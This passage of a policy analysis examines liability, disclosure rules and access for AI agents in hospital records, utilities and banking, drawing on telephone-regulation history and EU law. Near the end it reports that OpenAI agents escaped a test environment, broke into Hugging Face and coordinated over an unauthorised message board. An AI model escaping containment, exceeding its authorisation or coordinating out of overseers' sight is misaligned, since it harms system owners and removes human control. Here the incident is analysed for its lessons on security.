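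Outside testing can improve a platform's product, but here it took years. The first large independent test came about three years after the first release, and the multicentre test of version 2 came more than three years after its release. Wong and colleagues got Epic Systems' figures for version 2 from a video meeting with two of its employees, which suggests that the company had not published them in a form the researchers could cite. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. If the original misses a patient today, Epic knows that a better version exists and the hospital could have installed it, but the doctor waiting for an alert may not know which version is running.

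Outside researchers have found similar gaps in Epic Systems' other prediction tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined independent tests of five tools that predict sepsis, deterioration, unplanned readmission, the need for end-of-life care and missed appointments. Accuracy was lower and more variable than the company had reported. The review mostly covers first versions, and Epic Systems has since updated several of them.

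None of these studies covers Emmie, Art or Penny, which generate text or carry out tasks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) cites estimates that large language models make false statements 8 to 20% of the time when supporting clinical decisions. Models have improved quickly, so these estimates may overstate the errors of the assistants hospitals use now, but a hospital needs a current test of the product it uses to know.

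### The American duty to disclose

In December 2023 ONC adopted the first federal requirement that suppliers explain the predictive AI built into certified EHRs. From January 2025, suppliers had to show users 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each tool. These include who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, what data was used to train and test it, and whether it uses demographic data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Suppliers also had to assess and manage each tool's risks.

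The duty fell on the platform. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty covered any predictive tool supplied as part of a certified product, even if another company had built it. A developer that sold its tool directly to hospitals and had no certified product did not have the same duty.

ONC removed both requirements in its October 2026 final rule. The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the change in a letter that lists ONC's four reasons: clinicians lacked the time or training to use the information, the expected benefits had not appeared, competing technology companies did not face the same duty, and removing it would encourage innovation.

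ONC said it had found no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute. Opponents replied that bedside doctors were never the main readers. In an essay in The Regulatory Review, Michael Craige, who runs the company Precoh, argued that the information mainly served the procurement and quality staff who compare products. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some made the same point, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

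In a California inquiry that began in 2022, many hospitals told the state that they relied on suppliers' own assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and that suppliers kept important details secret. Those answers show that hospitals needed information, but not that the federal duty met that need. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called transparency important. This doesn't refute ONC's complaint about low use, because people can call information important and still not read it.

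ONC's evidence is thin too. Healthcare Dive quotes the proposal as finding "no publicly available evidence" that the duty had improved patient care. But the duty had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed removing it, which left little time for hospitals to choose a different product and for researchers to measure the result. ONC's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, not just the removal of this duty.

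The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. A platform had to document a sepsis model that a rival could sell without the same paperwork. ONC could have tried to extend the duty to rivals, although its certification programme gives it no direct power over companies without certified products. ONC's solution treats suppliers more equally but leaves hospitals with less information about all of them.

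Disclosure would have helped only partly with the first sepsis model. A careful hospital could have noticed the billing codes and antibiotic orders and run its own test. But the disclosure would still have shown the company's figure of 0.76 to 0.83, because nobody had yet run the Michigan test that found 0.63. Many hospitals don't test their AI for accuracy or bias, so the information would have protected patients only where someone acted on it.

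In its final reasons, ONC left the safety of algorithms to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and to a federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many predictive tools in EHRs fall outside FDA review. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or age. This is harder if the supplier doesn't list the factors its tool uses. Scheduling tools can also discriminate. California's letter describes an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that the clinic could double-book their slots. It double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often.

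Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 facts in their purchase contracts, and again whenever the supplier updates the model. A large health system may be able to get these terms, but a small hospital has little chance of making Epic Systems add a clause. An outside developer that wants the small hospital's business will probably have to answer its questions. Ending the duty could therefore leave hospitals knowing more about an outside agent than about the platform's own.

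Requirements to record what software did are safer for now. The *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that ONC had also proposed dropping certification criteria for audit logs, which record who viewed or changed a patient's data. The final rule kept the basic privacy and security requirements, according to Pennic. An audit log can show that the agent wrote the wrong dose, but not how the developer tested the agent.

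### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. The provider of a "high-risk" system must manage its risks, document and test it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to supervise the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

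The act's high-risk list includes a critical infrastructure category, which covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. An AI system falls into this category only if it is a safety component in one of these areas. Hospitals and banks are not in this category, but other parts of the act cover emergency triage, credit scoring and many medical devices. An agent that only moves hospital appointments probably isn't high-risk.

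Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties and narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a safety component's intended purpose must now be to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A tool used only to improve performance or convenience doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as covering only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and as excluding tools used only for information, optimisation or cybersecurity.

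A water company might use an agent to run its pumps when electricity is cheap. The agent is meant to cut costs, which suggests it falls outside the high-risk rules. But if a bad decision could let pressure drop and allow dirty water into the pipes, the agent's failure would endanger people. The supplier and the water company might not know which duties they have until a regulator or court decides.

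| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The EU's new Product Liability Directive starts to apply |
| 28 December 2026 | The American duty to disclose source attributes ends |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties start for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |
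| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for use by public authorities |

The European Commission expects the delay to give time for technical standards. The delay also gives suppliers a reason to sell early, since stand-alone systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later. Developers often change the models behind AI agents, so some agents may lose this exemption quickly.

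The act has no separate role for a platform that lets another company's agent connect. If the platform neither sells nor uses the agent, it is probably neither a provider nor a deployer. Listing the agent in its marketplace might make the platform a distributor, which has to check that a high-risk system carries the required marking and documents. A platform that only accepts the connection could be able to shut the agent off everywhere but have no duty under the act to monitor it.

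Supervision depends partly on who made the underlying model. According to Orrick, under the amendments the Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It would supervise an assistant that Google built on Gemini, while national authorities would normally supervise an EHR supplier's agent that ran on another company's model.

### The Product Liability Directive

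The AI Act regulates how companies make and use AI, while the new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects in later updates. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

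Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A patient who bled after taking the wrong dose could claim, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover its own costs. A bank customer whose AI agent paid the wrong person couldn't claim either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

A company can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. In the prescription example, the $60,000 limit might still bind the hospital, but the patient could claim the full loss directly from the developer if the agent was defective. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the whole amount from any of them.

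The platform is clearly exposed to liability if its own agent is defective, but its liability for an outside agent is less certain. Manufacturers are liable for defective components within their control, which can include software that another company connects with the manufacturer's consent. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending a brand. A platform that publishes an API is therefore less exposed than one that presents an outside agent as part of its own product.

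If approving an agent exposes a platform to claims, the platform may refuse outside agents or admit them with little vetting. Courts would have to decide whether an approval process like Epic Systems' counts as consent. A platform that examines agents for safety but leaves them under their developers' names has a good argument that its approval does not.

The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules reduce the advantage a platform gains from holding the logs, but they don't help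 if nobody recorded the relevant event.

### Industrial control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the main international guidance on AI in industrial control, places most of the responsibility on operators. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian government's cyber security centre and agencies from several other countries published it in December 2025. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

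The guidance is voluntary. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI before using it, keep people in charge of important decisions, and be able to fall back on safe manual operation. It warns against using large language models to make safety decisions. Operators remain responsible for safety even when a supplier has built AI into the equipment, though the agencies advise them to demand information about that AI from suppliers.

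There are good reasons to hold the operator responsible. It knows the plant, employs the engineers and can shut a valve by hand, while a distant supplier may not know that a hospital depends on a particular water main. But a small water company is in much the same position as the doctor signing 40 prescriptions, because it has to catch errors in software it can't inspect. The guidance gives it good questions to ask but no power to make a supplier answer, and the supplier's warranty may limit which alternatives it can install.

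### Concentration and the evidence

An operator that buys its AI from the platform has one company to hold responsible. In the prescription case, the hospital and the patient would not have to work out whether the old dose came from a faulty API or a faulty agent, since the same supplier made both. That company would have the model, its instructions, each request and the patient's record. When several companies are involved, it may not become clear who was at fault. In the dispute over patient records, SelfRx denied asking for the more than 100,000 records taken under its name, and nobody has publicly established who did.

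But a single supplier also chooses what to log, how long to keep it and how to describe a failure. Microsoft corrected its unsupported account of the stolen key only after the review board pressed it. The sepsis model improved after researchers with access to a hospital's own records tested it.

A customer can get better evidence if it is powerful enough to demand it. In six states, Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI that reviews requests for treatment. Nonalgorithmic describes government records showing that Medicare's managers sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised that to 84%, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests the AI hadn't. Part of the suppliers'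 pay comes from the savings on denials, so they have little reason to look for such errors.

Medicare could see the problems because it kept records of both the AI's answers and the final decisions. It also had six suppliers, so it could act against one without stopping the whole programme. But it did not announce the problems, and the public learned of them only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the records. A hospital has less power over its EHR supplier, because it can't realistically replace that supplier over one bad product.

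A hospital's leverage in a dispute with its supplier depends largely on whether it can switch off the supplier's agent and keep the record system. If an outside agent is already connected, the hospital can move the work to it while the supplier investigates. If only the supplier's agent has write access, the work goes back to staff, and the hospital may no longer employ enough people to do it.

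## Which rules could open access without lowering safety?

A hospital can't keep a second AI agent in reserve if its EHR supplier refuses to connect one. The closest precedent for admitting outside AI systems to critical services is the American telephone system. AT&T, which ran most of it, barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment because, it said, such equipment could damage the network. Federal regulators ended the ban in 1968 and later set a public technical standard for outside equipment.

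### From the Carterfone to registered telephones

AT&T's tariff, the list of prices and conditions it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), banned any device the telephone company had not supplied. The ban covered even the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece. In 1956 a federal appeals court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The FCC then told AT&T to allow harmless devices, but AT&T's revised tariff still prohibited equipment that connected the telephone system to anything else.

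The Carterfone let a telephone caller talk to someone on a two-way radio. Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. An operator at a radio base station made the connection by placing the telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle. Telephone companies warned customers that they faced penalties for using it. Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court referred the technical questions to the FCC.

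AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for making the whole system work. It said outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and its makers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) found no adequate evidence for these claims. It held AT&T's tariff unlawful because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones, and discriminatory because AT&T allowed its own connecting equipment. Telephone companies could still set reasonable standards and exclude devices that caused harm. The Supreme Court of California later read the decision as requiring actual or probable harm, not just possible harm.

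AT&T responded by requiring, from January 1969, that customers who connected outside equipment directly use a protective device supplied by AT&T, according to History of Computer Communications. Critics told the FCC that AT&T was again assuming in advance that outside equipment would cause harm. SAP's Agent Gateway is a similar arrangement, since outside agents may enter only through a component that SAP supplies and can charge for.

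State regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customer-owned equipment and concluded in 1973 that it had harmed telephone service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customer-owned equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. A platform that counts the errors of outside agents should also publish the error rate of its own agents.

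In October 1975 the FCC decided that customers could connect equipment directly to the telephone network if it met a federal standard, which ran to 112 pages of specifications and procedures. A federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1977. AT&T also had to certify its own products, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*. In 1978 the FCC rejected a proposal that every basic telephone service include one telephone owned by the telephone company. Supporters had defended the proposal partly on safety grounds.

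The FCC later replaced about 130 pages of technical criteria with a few pages of principles and left the details to private standards bodies (FCC, 2001). Manufacturers could use an independent certifier or declare compliance themselves, and the FCC kept its power to enforce the rules and settle disputes.

### Why the telephone rules worked

Registration worked largely because the FCC defined harm narrowly. The current rules, in the eCFR's *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network*, list four kinds of harm: electrical danger to telephone company staff, damage to the company's equipment, billing faults, and worse service for anyone not on the call. A telephone with poor sound mainly bothers the person who bought it, so regulators didn't have to judge sound quality. Laboratories could measure the electrical properties that mattered.

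Under the same rules, a telephone company may, if necessary, immediately disconnect approved equipment that malfunctions, but it must promptly tell the customer, allow time to correct the fault and explain how to complain to the FCC. It must also supply the technical information that others need to make compatible equipment. Regulators could apply these disconnection and disclosure rules to AI agents with few changes, but testing the agents would be much harder.

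| | Telephone equipment | AI agent in a hospital's EHR |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | A faulty signal or dangerous voltage | A wrong change that the software accepts as valid |
| Who bears it | The telephone company and other callers | Patients, who did not choose the agent |
| Behaviour after approval | Mostly the same until someone modifies the device | Varies between requests and changes with a new model |
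| Useful test | Laboratory measurements before sale | Many realistic tasks, followed by monitoring in use |

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one task in 10,000. The agent would have to complete about 30,000 independent test tasks without a serious mistake, because an agent with exactly that error rate would have just under a 5% chance of passing that test. If the developer changed the model, the tests would have to start again. The result would apply only to work resembling the test tasks. Outside tests of Epic Systems' first sepsis model, for example, gave very different results at different hospitals.

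A laboratory can test whether an agent's connecting software identifies itself, stays within its permissions and rate limits, keeps a log and stops when the operator withdraws access. A public standard could cover these functions much as the FCC's standard covered telephones. Mistakes of judgement are harder to check and need other safeguards, such as a clinician's signature, a cap on hourly changes, and monitoring.

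### Equal treatment

The FCC eventually made AT&T's equipment meet the same standard as everyone else's. The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would apply a similar principle to consumer AI. A large online platform with its own agent would have to give outside agents "functionally equivalent" access (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). The bill covers individuals' shopping, social media, banking and similar activities, so it would not help a hospital that wants to connect a scheduling agent.

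*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes banning unjust discrimination by companies that supply AI models. Its main example is Anthropic, which cut off the coding tool Windsurf from its Claude models in 2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. A developer of hospital agents could therefore depend on an EHR supplier for records and on another company for its model, and both may also compete with it. An equal-treatment rule for EHR suppliers would not cover the model supplier.

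Equal treatment would mainly burden platforms with engineering work, since they would have to document and support functions for outsiders that they could otherwise change whenever they liked. The most likely failure is a long dispute over what counts as equivalent, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects under Warner's bill. For example, an EHR supplier's own agent might read the database directly while outside agents get the same data through a slower API. Requiring the supplier's agent to use the public API would make compliance easier to check but might make that agent worse. Platforms could still set conditions as strict as they like, as long as their own agents also meet them.

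### Independent certification

Warner's bill would also make agent providers register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could authorise independent bodies to certify them. Certified providers would be presumed to be meeting their duties, though others could challenge that presumption with evidence. Those duties include following the user's instructions and keeping real-time records of the agent's actions.

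Platforms would have to file their security standards with the FTC, making them public. A platform could refuse an agent on privacy or security grounds, but it would have to publish its reasons and give the provider time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days in the June draft). The provider could then appeal to the FTC. These terms closely match the tests for a genuine safety rule, and a health regulator could adopt the same procedure.

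The FTC would have up to 180 days to evaluate an agent, while Google's certifiers for assistants on Android will have four weeks. A developer might replace its model before the FTC finished. Certification would work better if it covered the developer's process for testing and gradually releasing updates, and if every request included the version of the agent that sent it. Under the telephone rules, anyone who modifies approved equipment without the authority of the company responsible for it takes over that responsibility. The same principle could apply to a company that changes a certified agent.

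Certification can also fail because developers usually pay their certifiers, which may give the certifiers a reason to be lenient. Expensive tests would exclude small developers, as Zhang and Xu's model of certified delegation predicts. Warner's bill leaves open who pays for the harm when a certified agent misunderstands an instruction or is manipulated by a prompt injection. It only tells the FTC to develop proposals for dealing with harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes. A health regulator would need to settle who pays before allowing agents to change prescriptions.

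### Identification and credentials

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people entitled to use an online service should normally be able to use it through an agent. The agent would identify itself and whoever authorised it, and the platform would disclose which agents it blocks and why. A platform could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means. Safety tests that reveal a credible way for an agent to cause harm would be enough to justify a restriction, even if no accident had occurred.

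Most of the technology already exists. The paper proposes extending OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one program use an account on another without the password, so that the credential links the agent to the person it acts for. SAP's guidance already recommends something similar. MCP raises a problem because it connects programs that have no previous relationship. Nalley (2026) explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that developers traditionally registered an application with a service in advance, and that without this step attackers can trick users into granting access. MCP's maintainers are working on registries and conformance tests to address this.

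A credential shows who is asking, but the request may still be dishonest or the agent incompetent. For example, GuardDog got patient records for law firms through a recognised network. Identification can also put honest developers at a disadvantage, because a platform that bans agents can easily block one that identifies itself but may miss one that poses as a person. Developers therefore have a reason to identify their agents only if the platform must admit those that qualify. Pattison and colleagues think transparency rules are the easiest part to enact. If a legislature passed only those rules, agents could become easier to exclude.

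The paper also relies on customers leaving platforms that block their agents, which is plausible for a shopping website but not for an EHR system. One objection is that platforms own their infrastructure and under *Trinko* generally have no duty to help rivals. Pattison and colleagues reply that they want a new law, and they point out that users may already choose ad blockers and screen readers. A hospital agent differs from these tools because it can alter the records of people who never authorised it.

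### Who governs MCP?

The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed, and other AI projects since December 2025. The nonprofit Linux Foundation set it up with eight "Platinum" members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2025). Each has a seat on the committee that reviews new projects, and none runs a hospital or a power grid. The foundation had 305 members by October 2026, including the Royal Bank of Canada (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

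Under Model Context Protocol's published rules, a group of core maintainers, not the foundation, decides what goes into the MCP standard by voting on proposals. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only the leads can propose changes to the rules themselves, and each change needs approval from two thirds of the core maintainers and from a Linux Foundation company. Seats belong to individuals, not employers, but both leads work for Anthropic. In April, Den Delimarsky became the second lead and an Amazon engineer joined the core maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

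This gives employees of one AI company the final say over a standard that its competitors use. There is no sign that they have used this power against a rival, and OpenAI and Anthropic developed an MCP extension together. The licence lets anyone copy the standard and develop it separately, which limits what the leads could gain by abusing their position.

For operators, the larger weakness is still that each platform decides which functions to offer through MCP. SAP joined the Agentic AI Foundation as a "Gold" member within days of its launch. *SAP at the Agentic AI Foundation* (Fempel, 2026) explains that SAP wanted to be present while the rules were being written. Four months after joining, SAP restricted outside agents in its API policy, so supporting an open standard is weak evidence that a platform is open.

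Rules could open access by listing the functions that platforms in each sector must offer. In healthcare, HL7 could define standard operations for cancelling or moving an appointment, and ONC could require certified electronic health record systems to offer them, as it already does for reading records. Developing these standards would take years, and suppliers on the standards committees might agree only to functions they already offer.

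### Terms in purchasing contracts

Operators can also ask for access in their contracts without waiting for a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to require agent suppliers to cover security, logging, notice of incidents and liability, and to give each agent only the permissions it needs. Those terms protect the operator from the outside developer. The contract with the platform could contain others:

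| Term in the platform's contract | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A list of functions, including write access, open to any agent that meets published conditions | Missing functions |
| The same conditions for the platform's own agent | Self-preferencing |
| A year's notice before the platform removes an API or tightens its terms, except in an emergency | Restrictions after the operator has become dependent |
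| A ceiling on the price of agent requests | Fees that make outside agents unprofitable |
| Complete logs for every agent | Disputes over who caused an error |
| The right to switch off the platform's agent and keep the rest of the software | Dependence on one agent |

The cost is mainly legal work and perhaps a higher price for the software. The likely obstacle is hospitals' weak bargaining power. They buy EHR systems so rarely that most would have to wait years for a good chance to negotiate, and a supplier that is gaining customers can refuse. Hospitals could negotiate together, but even DSAG, which represents many SAP customers, did not get the written assurance it wanted on existing integrations. Governments that buy software for public hospitals have more bargaining power and could publish their terms for smaller buyers to copy.

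### Separating the platform from its AI business

Structural separation would remove a platform's reason to favour its own agent. A legislature or court could make the platform sell its AI business, or run it as a separate company that gets access on the same terms as everyone else.

In the 1970s, AT&T wanted to sell data processing as well as telephone service. In May 1979 the FCC proposed letting dominant telephone companies offer such services only through separate subsidiaries. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T objected that it would lose the economic benefits of combining the businesses, and the Justice Department thought the FCC lacked the authority to require separation. The FCC adopted a version of the rule in 1980, but in 1986 it decided to replace separation with rules on equal connections and accounting.

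Few people propose separation for AI in critical services. Texas's suit against Epic Systems could lead to structural changes, but Ramzanali and Wheeler would let model suppliers build their own applications as long as they don't discriminate. Under separation, operators would also lose the convenience of buying one product from one company, and after an accident they would again have to work out whether the agent or the record system was at fault.

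A court would also struggle to decide where the platform ends, because a sepsis score or a tool that drafts a doctor's notes is partly AI and partly an ordinary feature of the record system. The FCC had similar difficulty with services that combined data processing and communications. Separation makes most sense as a remedy for a platform that has repeatedly broken an equal-treatment rule.

### The case against mandated access

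The fee partly determines how much a duty to give access would discourage investment. Warner's bill would let platforms charge agent providers, or limit their use, only when that use exceeded reasonable levels. European banks also had to provide free APIs, and fintech companies complained that many worked badly. A fee that covered the platform's costs and a modest return would give the platform more reason to maintain the connection. The fee would also need to be public, so that the platform couldn't use it to exclude rivals.

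Security is a more serious objection. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI then reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation by the research organisation METR, which found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it.

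These agents had no permission to enter, so a rule about admitting approved agents would not have let them in. But the attack shows how quickly a large group of agents can search for weaknesses, and every new interface gives them another place to search. Davis Wright Tremaine considers it an open question how mandated access would affect security. A regulator could reduce the risk by opening functions in stages, starting with reading and drafting, and by letting platforms disconnect an agent immediately, as telephone companies can with faulty equipment.

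Regulators might also mandate a particular interface too early. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a paper from a US research centre on law and economics, argues that detailed advance rules such as the Digital Markets Act age quickly and that premature intervention could discourage innovation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version of MCP as a break with the earlier standard, so a law that had copied the 2025 version would already be out of date. The FCC's later approach avoids this by putting principles in the law and leaving the technical criteria to standards bodies that can revise them. Warner's bill would similarly have a federal standards agency identify suitable open protocols.

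ICLE's case for waiting is that the success of new companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic suggests AI markets are still competitive. This argument is reasonable for chatbots, which people can switch between in minutes, but much weaker for hospital records and core banking software, where the largest suppliers were established long before AI agents existed and few customers leave.

### Government as gatekeeper

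Replacing a platform's judgement with a government's works only if the government follows clear rules. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

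A government may have good reasons to stop a dangerous model and may have to keep some of them secret to avoid helping attackers, but it can still publish its criteria, the deadline for a decision and the way to appeal. The Information reported in November that officials would not disclose how the administration's AI testing framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). A 2018 law also exempts most export control decisions from the court review that federal agencies ordinarily face. By contrast, telephone makers could read the FCC's technical criteria, and the state regulators who opposed registration could challenge it in court.

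A sudden withdrawal can also disrupt critical services. A hospital whose agent ran on one of Anthropic's withdrawn models would have had to switch to another model or do without the agent for nearly three weeks, although neither the hospital nor its EHR supplier had done anything wrong. A regulator that certifies these agents could require developers to test a backup model from another company in advance, and could give operators notice of a withdrawal unless the danger was immediate.
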